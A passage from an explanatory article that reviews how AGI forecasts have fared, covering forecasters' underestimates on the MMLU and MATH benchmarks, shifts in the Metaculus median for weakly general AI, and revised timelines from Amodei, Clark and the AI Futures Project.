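The central estimates are between about two and four years, even though the starting points range from passing a few tests to automating all AI research. A later starting point should give a much shorter interval, so either the forecasters disagree about the pace of progress, or some of them expect AI to pass the tests and automate research at nearly the same time. The estimates also aren't fully independent, because many Metaculus forecasters have probably read Davidson's and the AI Futures Project's work.

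### How earlier forecasts turned out

So far, forecasts can be scored only on progress toward AGI. In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict the best scores AI would reach by June 2022 on two tests, MMLU and MATH. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and MATH has problems from high school mathematics competitions.

| Test | Best score in August 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
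|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 67.5% |
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |

The forecasters expected the MATH score to rise 6 points, and it rose 43. They had predicted a score of about 50% for 2025, so progress they expected to take four years took less than one. Few people in the field expected language models to improve so quickly at mathematics, so the forecasters were not being careless.

The Metaculus date for weakly general AI has moved in the opposite direction. In October 2025, the median forecast was September 27, 2027. By July 2026, nine months later, the median had moved 11 months later, so the expected wait had grown by two months.

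But a median can move later just because time passes. In October 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the milestone would arrive by April 9, 2026 (the lower quartile), and it did not. If they had learned nothing else, they should have removed those early dates and scaled up the rest. The new median would then be the date by which they had originally given a 62.5% chance. That date falls between the old median and the old upper quartile of May 2031, probably around the end of 2028 or in the first half of 2029. The actual median in July was earlier, at August 2028. So forecasters seem to have shifted somewhat toward expecting the milestone sooner, even though the median moved later. The comparison is only approximate, because the group of forecasters changed and some of them rarely update.

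The milestone can also be delayed for reasons unrelated to ability. It requires a public demonstration that includes an old Atari game, and companies have little reason to spend time on such a demonstration.

Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this had happened at Anthropic but conceded that it was not yet true overall, and Mowshowitz considers the prediction clearly wrong. A technology can spread through a company that builds it much sooner than through a whole industry, so forecasters need to specify which they mean.

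In March 2025, Clark told Politico that Anthropic expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, dates that are now close. In *Import AI 480*, he writes that the world is in the early stages of the singularity, which he defines as a period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them. Someone could agree with that description and still deny that the systems he predicted have arrived, because the definition depends on how well people keep up, not on how many things AI can do.

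The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both later and earlier. By December 2025 it had moved its date for superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Kokotajlo said at the time that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the group's April 2025 scenario. Eleven months later the group thought AI was speeding up research more than the scenario had predicted for that date. Changes of several years within 20 months suggest that the latest date could easily move again.

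These cases are too few to show a general bias toward early or late dates. They suggest that forecasters have tended to underestimate AI scores on tests that a program can mark, and to predict events too early when those events also depend on the choices of companies and other people. Forecasts of AI that can do research may also underestimate progress if that progress depends mostly on measurable experiments. If the definition of AGI requires AI to do real jobs, forecasts are more likely to be too early.
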